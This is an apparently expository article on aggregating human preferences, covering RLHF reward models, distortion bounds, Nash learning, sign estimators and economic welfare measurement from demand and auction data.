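Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme that helps poorer students pay for college. Training on all users' pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which hurts the poorer students much more than it helps the majority.

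Pooling ranks options by average utility if deviations from each option's average are independent across options and all follow the same distribution, except for some unusual distributions. This condition is plausible for random errors but less so for opinions about the Pell Grant, where income explains the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without such a condition, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons.

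They also tested how pooling affects a real dataset, in which people judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A score trained only on the harmlessness judgements ranked the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for a score trained only on the helpfulness judgements and 25.1% for one trained on both.

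Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Ranking answers by the 1st percentile of this distribution penalises those that people disagree about. In the better of their two versions, this reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4% and predicted helpfulness judgements with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary score. The distribution shows where people disagree, but ranking answers by a low percentile is not the same as ranking them by average utility.

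### Why people might lie

Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that annotators, the people who supply the comparisons, may gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under Borda count. In the table above, if everyone in the 55% group falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 45% and C's rises to 50%. A then wins with 55%, and each member of the group gets a utility of 10 instead of 2. The lie works as long as more than 35% of all annotators tell it, so one person acting alone can do very little.

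This lie happens to raise average utility. But the first group's utilities could instead be 3, 2 and 0, and the second group's 0, 10 and 1. The rankings would be the same and the lie would still work, but average utility would fall from 5.6 to 1.65. An analyst who sees only the pooled comparisons can't tell which case applies.

### Measuring the loss

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced *distortion* in 2006 to compare voting rules by how much welfare they can lose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare of the outcome a rule chooses. In the 70–30 example, suppose each person's less preferred option has utility 0. Then A's average utility is 0.7 and B's is 0.9, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.29. This ratio depends on the zero point. Adding 1 to every utility would lower it to 1.12.

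The 2021 survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* gives an example of a larger welfare loss that noise-free votes don't reveal. Suppose half the voters narrowly prefer a to b and get utility of about ½ from either option. The other half get utility 1 from b and 0 from a. The vote is tied, but b produces about three times as much total welfare as a.

With no limits on utility, the loss can be much worse. One voter might have a utility of a billion for an option that everyone else ranks last. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) reports that, without such limits, deterministic rules have unbounded distortion and rules that choose by lottery have distortion at least proportional to the number of options, m.

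Researchers therefore usually assume a scale, such as each voter's utilities being non-negative and adding up to 1. With m options, plurality, which picks the option with the most first places, then has a distortion of at most m². The winner gets at least 1/m of the first places, and a voter's favourite must be worth at least 1/m to them, so the winner's average utility is at least 1/m². No option's average can exceed 1, so the best average is at most m² times the winner's. No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

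Choosing one of m options at random guarantees an average utility of 1/m, so with ten options its distortion bound is 10, compared with 100 for plurality. Craig Boutilier and co-authors proved in 2012 that even the best lottery has distortion at least on the order of √m. The lottery in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) achieves this order.

These bounds describe the worst possible votes, and the guarantee for a particular set of votes can be much better. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* includes a three-option election where choosing the first option with probability 59% and the second with probability 41% gives a distortion of about 1.54. The worst case can also be a poor guide to choosing a rule. Few voting theorists would recommend plurality over Borda count, even though plurality's worst-case distortion is as low as that of any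 rule without a lottery and Borda's is infinite.

### Distortion in language models

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study distortion when people's answers contain Bradley–Terry noise. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the chance of choosing x over y is the logistic function of β times the utility difference. A larger β means more predictable answers. With one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

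(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is close to β/2 when β is large. If there is no limit on how far training can change the model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this expression, and at least about β when β is large.

| β | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
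| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof of the lower bound uses a case where the data can't distinguish the best option from the others. For example, let β = 5, with 2.47% of people having a utility of 1 for one special option and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special option and 0.01 for each of the others. In every pair, each option is then chosen half the time, so the analyst can only guess which one is special, even though its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

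A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. It chooses a probability for each answer so that the resulting mixture wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other mixture. Gölz and colleagues derive the guarantee by bounding the logistic function with straight lines. If x is the mixture that Nash learning chooses and y is the one with the highest average utility, then

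P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ β × (¼ × average utility of x − s × average utility of y)

Here ¼ is the slope of the logistic function at zero, and s is its average slope between 0 and β. Since x wins at least half its comparisons against y, the left side is at least zero. The average utility of y is therefore at most 1/(4s) times that of x, which equals the expression above.

Nash learning limits the loss but doesn't eliminate it. In the 70–30 example it chooses A, because A wins 52.6% of the comparisons.

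RLHF can do much worse when developers limit how far training may move a model away from its original behaviour, as they usually do. Suppose β is 10 and a model can give answers a, b or c. One person in a thousand has a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a and c. Everyone else has utilities of 0.1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b beats c about 0.10% of the time and a about 0.06%. If c appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as a or b, these rare wins determine the scores, so b scores higher than a.

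Now suppose the original model almost never gives answer c and the limit on training prevents it from learning to. RLHF then favours b over a, although a has about 100 times the average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee because it compares a mixture only with others that satisfy the same limit. The example depends on a very uneven choice of comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the comparisons come from the model it trains.

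### When features replace a list of options

A bound that grows with the number of options is useless for a language model, because the number of possible answers is so large. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) gives a bound that depends on the number of features, d, instead. It assumes that a voter's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and that voters rank the options without noise. Weights and features are non-negative, and each voter's weights and each option's features add up to 1. Every voter's list of weights must also be an average of some of the options' feature lists, so the options have to be varied enough to cover the voters' tastes.

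One rule shortlists the option that scores highest on each of the d features, then holds a plurality vote among these options. Each voter gives at least one feature a weight of at least 1/d, and the shortlisted option for that feature scores at least 1/d on it, so at least one shortlisted option is worth at least 1/d² to that voter. The winner gets at least 1/d of the votes, so its average utility is at least 1/d³ and its distortion is at most d³. A lottery can reduce the distortion to the order of √d, which is the best possible. If the analyst knows the voters' rankings but not the options' features, another lottery achieves the order of d.

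For a particular set of rankings, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik compute the set of average weights that could have produced them, then find the option or lottery with the lowest distortion over that whole set. They tested this method on film ratings (100 people, 25 films) and a survey of opinions about abortion (100 people, five statements). It gave lower distortion than the other rules. Distortion also fell as they used more features, which surprised them because the worst-case bounds rise with the number of features, d.

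### The sign estimator

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues changes how the analyst fits the pooled answers. It still uses one anonymous comparison per person, but it chooses the scores that correctly predict the winner in as many comparisons as possible. The ordinary method also fits how often each option wins, so it can get some winners wrong when doing so matches the percentages better.

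The sign estimator ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric. Symmetry means that for any pair of options A and B, a preference for A that is 2 units stronger than average is as common as one that is 2 units weaker. Opposite deviations then cancel, so the vote splits 50:50 if A and B have the same average utility, and A wins more than half the votes if its average is higher.

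Preferences in the 70–30 example aren't symmetric around the average, because the majority's preference for A is 1.2 units above it and the minority's is 2.8 below. A wins 52.6% of the comparisons, so the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the ordinary fit and chooses A. In a symmetric group with the same average, half might prefer A by 2.6 units and half might prefer B by 3. B would then win 51.1% of the comparisons, and both methods would choose it.

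The methods can give different results when they fit one set of weights to many comparisons. Suppose half a town gives play space a weight of 4 and quiet a weight of 0, while the other half gives them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are 2 and 0.5, a ratio of 4 to 1. If differences between plans follow a normal distribution, the ordinary fit gives a ratio of only about 1.8 to 1. Aouad and colleagues show that this fit gives more weight to people whose answers are less predictable, so people who care strongly count for less. A change that adds one unit of play space and removes three units of quiet would raise average utility by 0.5, but under the ordinary fit it would count as a loss. The sign estimator recovers the ratio of 4 to 1 because two groups of equal size are always symmetric around their average.

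The sign estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes about eight times as many answers. The error of earlier, equally general methods shrank roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of answers and d is the number of features, which is too slow to be useful with a hundred features. Finding the exact best scores can be computationally intractable, so in practice Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

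Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people based on survey answers from real Americans. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated each person's chance of preferring one answer to another for 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers fitted a list of weights to each simulated person and treated the average list as the truth. The angle between the estimated weights and this average was 63 degrees with the ordinary fit and 41 degrees with the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12% to 8%. The simulated population didn't satisfy the symmetry condition exactly, so the method can tolerate some departures from it. But the simulated people may disagree less, or in a more regular way, than real people do.

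### Several answers per person

A second answer from the same person can show how much people disagree, as in the case of Easton and Weston. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), Ali Shirali and co-authors showed in 2025 that training on pooled answers gives a different result from averaging each person's choice probabilities, and that the gap depends on how widely preferences vary.

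In the 70–30 group, people who compare A and B twice give the same answer both times in 69.8% of cases. In the group where everyone prefers A by 0.104 units, they do so in 50.1% of cases. A second answer therefore helps distinguish the two groups, but only if people think afresh each time instead of repeating the answer they remember.

Even fresh second answers don't always show which option is better on average. In a hypothetical third group, half the people prefer A by 1.65 units and half prefer B by 1.31. A wins 52.6% of the comparisons and people repeat their answers 69.8% of the time, as in the 70–30 group, but A's average utility is higher by 0.17. The two groups' answers differ only when people are asked at least three times. In the 70–30 group, 27.4% of people choose A three times in a row, compared with 30.0% in the third group.

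To get the highest average utility, the analyst must also sometimes choose an option that loses the vote. In the 70–30 example, B has the higher average utility but loses to the only other option. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with several answers per person, their lower bound still applies to any method that rarely picks an option that loses to every other option. Most voting theorists consider it desirable to avoid such options.

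### Keeping track of who answered

Anonymous data include only the answers, while individually labelled data also include who gave each one. With labels and enough answers, an analyst can estimate a majority preference of 1 and a minority preference of 3, take the average, and choose B. Pooling was supposed to avoid estimating individual preferences, which is hardest for the people who care most. Someone who prefers B by 3 units has a 62% chance of choosing it ten times out of ten, and a preference of 30 units would fit those ten answers even better.

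Shared features can reduce this problem, because answers about other options also help to estimate a person's weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features. They then describe a trained model by its *impact*, which is the average over the questions it will face of

(features of the first option − features of the second) × (chance of choosing the first − ½)

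If each person's weights are known, the sum of their weights times the impact gives their gain compared with choosing at random. For the single choice between A and B, let t be the chance of choosing A minus ½. Each member of the majority gains t and each member of the minority gains −3t, so the average gain is −0.2t, which is highest when the model always chooses B.

The same calculation can include a limit on harm. If nobody may lose more than 0.25 units compared with a coin toss, the model should choose B 75% of the time.

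Labels don't remove the incentive to lie. If the analyst takes reported preferences at face value, the majority can claim to prefer A by 2 units instead of 1, and the average then favours A by 0.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues study *strategyproof* rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. One holds a separate majority vote on each question the model will face. Another, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Both ignore how strongly people care. In the 70–30 example, majority voting chooses A, and random dictatorship chooses it 70% of the time. Reliably choosing B requires information about strength of preference, which people have a reason to exaggerate.

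Pooled training can be strategyproof in one special case, where it has the same expected effect as random dictatorship. This happens if people answer without noise, who answers doesn't depend on the question, and the model is later given the same mix of questions. The model must also choose at random in proportion to the fitted probabilities, instead of always choosing the option with the higher score.

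### Why average weights can still be identifiable

These failures seem to conflict with the theorem of Ge, Halpern and colleagues that one comparison per person identifies the average weights. A version of the 70–30 example with two features shows why both can be right. Let A have one more unit of the first feature than B, and let the weights be

- 30% of people: (−3, 0)
- 35% of people: (1, 2.83)
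- 35% of people: (1, −2.83)

As before, 70% prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 3, and the average weights are (−0.2, 0). Every weight vector now has length 3, which satisfies the theorem's condition up to a change of unit.

Suppose people answer without noise. If two options differ only in the first feature, 70% choose the one with more of it. But if they also differ in the second feature by more than about 0.35 units for every unit of the first, half of that 70% choose the other option, and the option with more of the first feature gets only 35%. When the analyst averages over questions in every direction, that option's losses outweigh its wins, and the estimate points towards B. One answer from each person is enough, as long as the questions cover all directions.

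The result depends on the fixed length. The analyst sees that most of the majority care much more about the second feature and concludes that they care little about the first. If the majority's weights were (1, 0), the estimate would favour A. In that case, noise could help, because the logistic function is almost straight when the options differ only slightly. Aouad and colleagues use a related condition, which requires the comparisons to include arbitrarily small differences in every direction.

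The theorems also involve different people and questions. Ge, Halpern and colleagues take a random sample of a large population and ask new questions in random directions. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik start with a fixed group of voters and their rankings of a fixed list of options. Those rankings limit the average weights to a region, and the worst case can be anywhere in it.

| | Ge, Halpern and colleagues | Gölz and colleagues | Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik |
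|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Weighted sum of features | Any values from 0 to 1 | Weighted sum of features |
| Scale | Weights have length 1 | Only the range is fixed | Weights add up to 1 |
| Questions | Any direction | Pairs from a fixed list | Rankings of a fixed list |
| People | Random sample | Random sample | Fixed group |
| Distortion of the best method | None, with unlimited data | About β/2 for large β | Order of √d |

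The comparison data that developers use to train language models usually fit the middle column best. The pairs of answers already exist, and nothing guarantees that annotators care equally about them. A developer who can generate new answers could relax one of these restrictions by asking about more directions, but would still need to defend the assumption of a common scale.

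## Reading welfare from total demand

Prices can reveal how strongly people prefer one option to another, which anonymous comparisons hide. In the 70–30 group, 70% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 3. Let one unit be worth €1 to everyone. If an analyst charges people for choosing A, the majority keep choosing it until the charge exceeds €1. If she pays people to choose A, the minority hold out until the payment exceeds €3. She can offer each person just one price, record only the share who choose A at each price, and still work out what people would pay on average to have A instead of B:

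0.7 × €1 − 0.3 × €3 = −€0.20

The negative sign means that B has the higher average utility, contrary to the pooled comparisons. Bradley–Terry noise doesn't change this result if the prices cover a wide enough range. In a plain comparison, a preference of 30 units looks almost the same as a preference of 3, but offering €10 to switch distinguishes them.

Economists use the same idea to estimate what a price change is worth to a whole population when they observe only total choices.

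### The area under the choice share

Suppose everyone chooses between A and B. A person's utility from an option is a common part, u(A) or u(B), plus a taste term that varies from person to person. Everyone picks the option that gives them more utility, and V is the average utility they get.

Now improve A by a tiny amount h for everyone. People who already choose A gain h, and people who stay with B gain nothing. A few people switch from B to A, and each of them gains at most h. The number of switchers is itself roughly proportional to h, so their gains add up to something of order h², which is negligible when h is small. V therefore rises by h times the share of people who choose A. Adding up many such steps gives

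change in V = ∫ (share choosing A) du(A)

This is the area under the curve that shows how A's share rises as A improves.

If the share follows the logistic function and the two options start out equally good, improving A by t units raises its share to e^t/(1 + e^t). For an improvement of 1 unit, the area is

∫ e^t/(1 + e^t) dt, from 0 to 1, which equals ln(1 + e) − ln 2 = ln((1 + e)/2), or about 0.62

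A's share rises from 50% to 73% along the way, so the average gain has to lie between 0.5 and 0.73.

The standard logistic model also has a direct formula for average utility, the *log-sum*:

V = ln(e^u(A) + e^u(B)) + a constant

When A improves from 0 to 1 and B stays at 0, V rises from ln 2 to ln(1 + e), again a gain of 0.62. The area formula is more general because it holds for any smooth distribution of tastes. Bhattacharya (2018), in *Empirical welfare analysis for discrete choice*, calls the link between shares and average utility the Daly–Williams–Zachary theorem.

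### What the formula takes for granted

The improvement has to be worth the same to everyone who chooses A. A price cut meets this condition if utility is *additive in money*, meaning that an option's utility is its value to the person plus the money they have left. A €1 cut is then worth €1 to every buyer. A quality improvement usually doesn't meet the condition. If everyone in a town already takes the bus and the buses become more frequent, riders might value the change at nothing or at €5 a week, and the number of riders would be the same either way.

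Additivity in money also rules out *income effects*, which are changes in what people choose as they become richer or poorer. That is reasonable for coffee but not for a car. Suppose Omar spends his whole budget of €100 on rice, and the price doubles from €1 to €2 a kilo. There are two standard ways to put a price on his loss:

- The *equivalent variation* is the loss of income that would have hurt him as much at the old price. That is €50, since he can now buy only half as much.
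- The *compensating variation* is the extra income he needs at the new price to be as well off as before. That is €100.

The area under his demand curve is 100 × ln 2, or about €69. Without income effects, all three numbers would be equal. They are also close for small price changes. For example, a 1% rise gives €0.99, €1.00 and €0.995.

Adding such amounts across people assumes that an extra unit of money is equally valuable whether a rich or a poor person gets it, as Bhattacharya and Komarova (2022) point out in *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice*. Demand data can't settle this comparison of utility between people.

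The formula also counts the random taste terms as part of people's welfare. Someone who switches to A gives up whatever they liked about B, so they gain less than the full unit. But if the random terms are mistakes, people give up nothing when they switch. Average utility then rises from 0 to 0.73 in the logistic example, because 73% of people end up with an option worth 1. Total choices are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to decide whether the random terms are tastes or mistakes.

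Finally, prices must not depend on tastes. If a bus company charges more in districts where few people own cars, ridership will stay high where fares are high. Demand will then look less sensitive to price than it is, and the analyst will overestimate what the buses are worth to people.

### A representative consumer

When people can buy goods in any quantity, economists often treat total demand as if it came from one person. This *representative consumer* has the whole population's income and would buy what the population buys. If she exists, an economist can recover her utility function from total demand and use it to judge policies.

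The economist W. M. Gorman worked out when total demand behaves like one person's regardless of who has the money. Each person's purchases of a good must have the form

aᵢ(prices) + b(prices) × incomeᵢ

where b is the same for everyone. If Ruth gives Omar €10, her purchases then fall by exactly as much as his rise, so the total doesn't change. Utility that is additive in money satisfies this condition, because an extra €10 changes nobody's purchases and just leaves them with €10 more. Other cases are rare. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, consider it fair to say that Gorman's representative consumer almost never exists.

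A weaker version exists more often. If each person's income is fixed and their preferences are *homothetic*, meaning that doubling their income would double their purchases of everything, total demand matches that of a single consumer whose preferences depend on how income is distributed. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2022) shows that if incomes can also change with prices in any way, a representative consumer fits almost any set of consistent purchases. The paper presents this as a warning, since we learn very little from a model that fits almost everything.

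Alan Kirman objected in 1992 that a representative consumer can be misleading even when one exists, because the representative consumer may prefer one policy while every real person prefers another. This can't happen when preferences are homothetic and incomes are fixed, but the representative consumer's preferences can still wrongly indicate whether the population gains or loses in total.

### The same demand with opposite gains

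Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give an example of this, shown here with the amounts multiplied by 100 to make it easier to follow. A country has €300 to spend on tea and coffee. It spends €100 on tea and €200 on coffee, whatever the prices. New tariffs would raise the price of tea from €1 to €32 and lower the price of coffee from €64 to €32. Would people be better off?

If everyone has the same tastes and spends a third of their money on tea and two thirds on coffee, their cost of living is

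(price of tea)^(1/3) × (price of coffee)^(2/3)

This rises from 16 to 32, so everyone's money is worth half as much. Measured by the equivalent variation, they lose €150 in total.

But the same total demand could come from tea drinkers with €100 and coffee drinkers with €200, none of whom want the other drink. The coffee drinkers can buy twice as much as before, which is worth €200 to them. The tea drinkers can buy only 1/32 as much, which is as bad as losing about €97. Together they gain €103. (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev print the gain as 63/32 in their smaller units, but their formula gives 33/32.)

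| Change in total welfare | Everyone alike | Tea drinkers and coffee drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent variation | −€150 | +€103 |
| Area under demand | −€208 | −€208 |
| Compensating variation | −€300 | −€3,000 |

So even someone who knew total demand exactly couldn't tell whether the equivalent variation is positive or negative. The compensating variation is negative in both cases but differs by a factor of ten, because the tea drinkers would need €3,100 more to buy as much tea as before.

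Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that, with homothetic preferences, using a representative consumer always yields the lowest possible total equivalent variation and the highest possible total compensating variation. Economists who study trade usually use the equivalent variation, which might help explain why they have found surprisingly small gains from trade.

Large price changes make the problem much worse. When price changes are small, the gap between the highest and lowest possible totals is at most about total income times half the square of the largest percentage change. If no price changes by more than 10%, the gap is at most about 0.5% of total income.

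Total demand does determine the area, and with homothetic preferences the area corresponds to a particular welfare function. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that the representative consumer's price level is a weighted geometric mean of everyone's price levels, with each person's share of total income as their weight. Her utility therefore changes by the same factor as a weighted Nash product of individual utilities. In the example, the coffee drinkers' utility doubles and the tea drinkers' falls to 1/32, so the product changes by a factor of

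2^(2/3) × (1/32)^(1/3) = ½

This matches the halving when everyone is alike. An analyst who uses this welfare function needs only total demand to learn how it changes, but she has to accept that someone with ten times the income counts ten times as much.

### Bounds on average surplus

More detailed data don't fully solve the problem. In a typical household survey, each household appears once, at one price and one income. *Individual Heterogeneity and Average Welfare* (Hausman and Newey, 2016) shows that such data identify only the distribution of purchases at each price and income, not the average exact surplus, which depends on how each household would respond to a change in its own price or income.

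An approximation shows where the missing information matters. Maes and Malhotra (2023), in *Robust Hicksian Welfare Analysis under Individual Heterogeneity*, express the compensating variation for a price rise of Δ as

loss = Δ × q + (Δ²/2) × (price response + q × income response)

Here q is what the household bought before, and the responses are how much its purchases change for each extra euro of price or income. The formula is exact when demand is linear in price and approximate otherwise.

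Suppose households buy 100 litres of petrol a month on average, and a tax raises the price by €0.50 a litre. An extra euro on the price reduces average purchases by 20 litres. The analyst doesn't know the income responses but is confident that each lies between 0 and 0.04 litres per euro. The average loss is then

€50 − €2.50 + (between €0 and €0.50)

or between €47.50 and €48.00. The range is narrow because the uncertain term is small. But the government collects €45 of this in tax, and economists often want the *deadweight loss*, which is the harm to households beyond what the government collects. That lies between €2.50 and €3.00, so the same uncertainty of €0.50 is now a fifth of the lower figure. Hausman and Newey found the same pattern in real data on petrol, with tight bounds on average surplus and wider bounds on average deadweight loss.

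Maes and Malhotra replace the assumed limits with an estimate. The uncertain term depends on the average of q × income response across households. A household's q² rises with income at a rate of 2q × income response, so the average they need is half the rate at which the average of q² rises with income. They can estimate that rate from a survey that observes each household at only one income. The method works only if people at slightly different incomes have the same mix of tastes, and it is less accurate for large price changes.

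They tested it on British household data, using price rises for food and services. The bounds were wide for both. A model with a representative consumer whose spending pattern could change with income came within 1.4% of their second-order estimate for food and 25.5% for services. A model that allowed tastes to differ but assumed homothetic preferences was off by 32.4% and 34.6%. For food at least, getting income effects right mattered more than allowing for differences in taste.

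### Choosing one option from a list

The results are much stronger when each person chooses exactly one option, such as a way of getting to work. Bhattacharya (2015), in *Nonparametric Welfare Analysis for Discrete Choice*, shows that the shares of people choosing each option then identify the whole distribution of gains and losses from a price change. This holds even when tastes differ in almost any way and income effects are large.

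Take a bus pass whose price rises from €40 to €50, among people with the same income:

| Price | Share who buy |
|---|---|
| €40 | 60% |
| €45 | 52% |
| €50 | 45% |

The 40% who never bought the pass lose nothing, and the 45% who still buy it at €50 lose the full €10. Another 8% would give up the pass between €40 and €45, so they lose less than €5, and the remaining 7% lose between €5 and €10. If the share of buyers falls in a straight line between the listed prices, the average loss is about €5.20, which is the area under the curve of that share from €40 to €50.

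This calculation gives the equivalent variation exactly, even with income effects. A commuter's loss exceeds €5, for example, if she would rather pay €45 for the pass out of her full income than go without it, which is also the condition for her to buy at €45. For the compensating variation, the analyst instead uses the share who would buy at €45 among people whose income is €5 higher. Neither measure requires the analyst to tell individual commuters apart.

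Bhattacharya (2018) extends this to simultaneous price changes. The area is then unreliable, because its size can depend on the order in which the analyst changes the prices. The equivalent and compensating variations don't have this problem, and choice shares still identify their distributions. In data on people's choice of fishing mode, his method and the log-sum led to opposite conclusions about how the effects of a change vary with income.

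| What the analyst wants to learn | What one observation per person provides |
|---|---|
| Gains from price changes, with one choice from a list | The exact distribution |
| Gains from adding or removing an option | The exact distribution, if the data include prices at which nobody buys it |
| Gains from better quality | Bounds |
| Gains from several price changes, if people can buy more than one option | Bounds |
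| How each person's gain relates to their initial welfare | Bounds |
| Average gains, for goods people buy in any quantity | Bounds |

*Panel data*, which follow the same people over time, can narrow some of these bounds. Capéau, De Sadeleer and Maes (2025), in *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice*, study whether the people who lose from a price change were already badly off. If 30% of commuters are badly off and 40% lose from a fare rise, the share in both groups could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, given only these figures. Panel data show how many people take the bus at the old fare and drive at the new one. If the data cover the necessary prices and people's tastes haven't changed, these switching rates identify how losses vary with welfare. Capéau and colleagues note that a short panel is generally not enough for goods that people can buy in any quantity.

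### Welfare levels and inequality

Bhattacharya and Komarova also use choice shares to estimate how well off people are, as well as how much they gain. They measure a person's welfare by the income that would leave them equally well off if none of the options were available. For someone who can buy private lessons for their child, this is their income plus whatever the chance to buy the lessons is worth to them. With one option at price p, average welfare among people with income y is

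y + ∫ (share who buy at price p + z, with income y + z) dz, from z = 0 upwards

Choice shares identify the whole distribution of this number, so the analyst can use welfare functions that penalise inequality. Pooled data with one comparison per person generally can't support such functions. The method works here because prices vary and the measure treats people with equal incomes as equally well off before they get access to the options.

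Bhattacharya and Komarova apply their method to Indian survey data on private tuition. Governments often judge a subsidy by how many more people use the service. This measure leaves out the benefit of the lower price to families that would have paid for lessons anyway. The subsidy that maximised use differed considerably from the one that maximised welfare in how much it gave families at each income level.

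Using the median gain instead of the average also limits the role of strong preferences. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) point out in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that the median doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. The median loss from the more expensive bus pass is about €6.40, because half the commuters would still buy it at €46.40.

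The median can still favour a policy that seriously harms a minority. In the 70–30 group, the median person would pay €1 to have A, so the median favours A, as a majority vote does. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey also show that the median violates the Pareto condition in their version of Harsanyi's theorem, and they justify it by a different condition on how often society chooses each policy. The average compensating variation can rate policy X above policy Y when the analyst compares each with current prices, yet show a loss when she evaluates a move from Y to X directly.

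### Testing for waste

Chambers and Echenique ask whether an allocation of goods could be *Pareto efficient*, given what each person has bought in the past. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no reallocation makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Their question requires neither money values nor comparisons between people.

Suppose Ann has 1 kg of rice and 3 kg of beans, while Bob has 3 kg of rice and 1 kg of beans. Ann once bought what Bob has now, when rice cost €2 per kg and beans cost €1. She spent €7 and could have bought her present basket for €5, so she must prefer Bob's basket. Bob once bought what Ann has now, when rice cost €1 and beans cost €2, so by the same reasoning he must prefer hers. Both would gain by swapping, so the present allocation is inefficient under any sensible utility functions that fit their purchases.

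The general test is whether the same goods could be reallocated in a way that is better according to the records. In such a reallocation, each person gets a basket that is an average of baskets they have revealed to be at least as good as their present one, and at least one person's average includes a basket they have revealed to be strictly better. Chambers and Echenique prove that an allocation could be efficient if and only if no such reallocation exists. Assuming diminishing returns doesn't change the test's result, because if any utility functions with reasonably well-behaved preferences make the allocation efficient, some with diminishing returns do too.

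Passing the test is weak evidence of efficiency. If Ann had no purchase records, any allocation between her and Bob would pass, because some utility function for her would make it efficient. Two allocations can each pass even though no single pair of utility functions makes both efficient. An efficient allocation can also be terrible, since giving everything to Bob is efficient if he always wants more. The test can identify waste, but it can't determine which efficient allocation has the highest welfare.

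The method also requires each person's purchases, so it needs more data than a method that uses only total demand. Chambers and Echenique adapt it to Nicholas Kaldor's criterion, which asks whether the people who gain from a policy could compensate those who lose. Their condition can show that the purchase records don't justify a policy by this criterion, but it doesn't detect every such case.

### Choices that markets don't offer

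In *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, Manski and Mullahy (2026) doubt that economists will learn much about a population's preferences from real choices. A choice doesn't reveal someone's full ranking of the options. They argue that identifying the distribution of utility functions requires unrealistically strong assumptions, and that credible assumptions usually leave a wide range of distributions possible.

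The results for bus passes partly answer this objection, because they identify the distribution of gains without identifying anyone's utility function. But they apply only where people choose from a list at prices that vary enough. Manski and Mullahy are interested in health, where nobody can buy a year without chronic pain, so no market price shows what it is worth.

They prefer surveys that ask people what they would choose in hypothetical situations. A survey can offer any trade-off, such as a shorter life in perfect health against a longer one in pain. But people's answers may differ from what they would do, especially if the question leaves out facts they would know when making the choice. Manski proposed in 1999 that researchers instead ask for the probability of choosing each option, so that respondents can express their uncertainty about what they would choose.

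## Bounding welfare from bids without inferring private values

Suppose Ann and Bob bid for a postcard in a *first-price auction*, where the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays that bid. Welfare is the postcard's value to whoever gets it, because the payment only moves money from the winner to the seller. An analyst sees the bids but not the values. If Ann wins with a bid of €0.40, that bid alone doesn't show how much she values the postcard or whether Bob values it more.

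### Working back from bids to values

The usual method assumes that each bid is the bidder's best response to how the others bid. Let G(b) be the chance that every rival bid is below b, and let g(b) be the rate at which that chance rises with b. A bidder with value v who bids b then expects to gain (v − b) × G(b). A slightly higher bid improves her chance of winning but reduces what she gains if she wins. At the best bid these effects cancel, which gives

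v = b + G(b)/g(b)

The analyst estimates G and g from past auctions and applies the formula to each bid. Suppose Ann's and Bob's values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between €0 and €1. At equilibrium, they both bid half their value. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) works through this example, which comes from the economist William Vickrey. Because Bob bids half his value, his bids are spread evenly between €0 and €0.50, so G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, and the formula gives v = 2b. Ann's bid of €0.40 therefore implies a value of €0.80.

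The difficult part is estimating g. The analyst can count how many of Bob's past bids fall in a small window around €0.40. With 10,000 auctions, a window €0.05 wide contains about 1,000 bids. That count varies by about 3% by chance, which moves Ann's inferred value by about €0.01. A narrower window is noisier because it contains fewer bids, while a wider one can add error because g may vary across it. For T auctions and a window of width h, the noise is proportional to 1/√(Th) and the error from variation in g can be proportional to h. The two balance when h is proportional to T^(−1/3), so the total error also shrinks as T^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many auctions.

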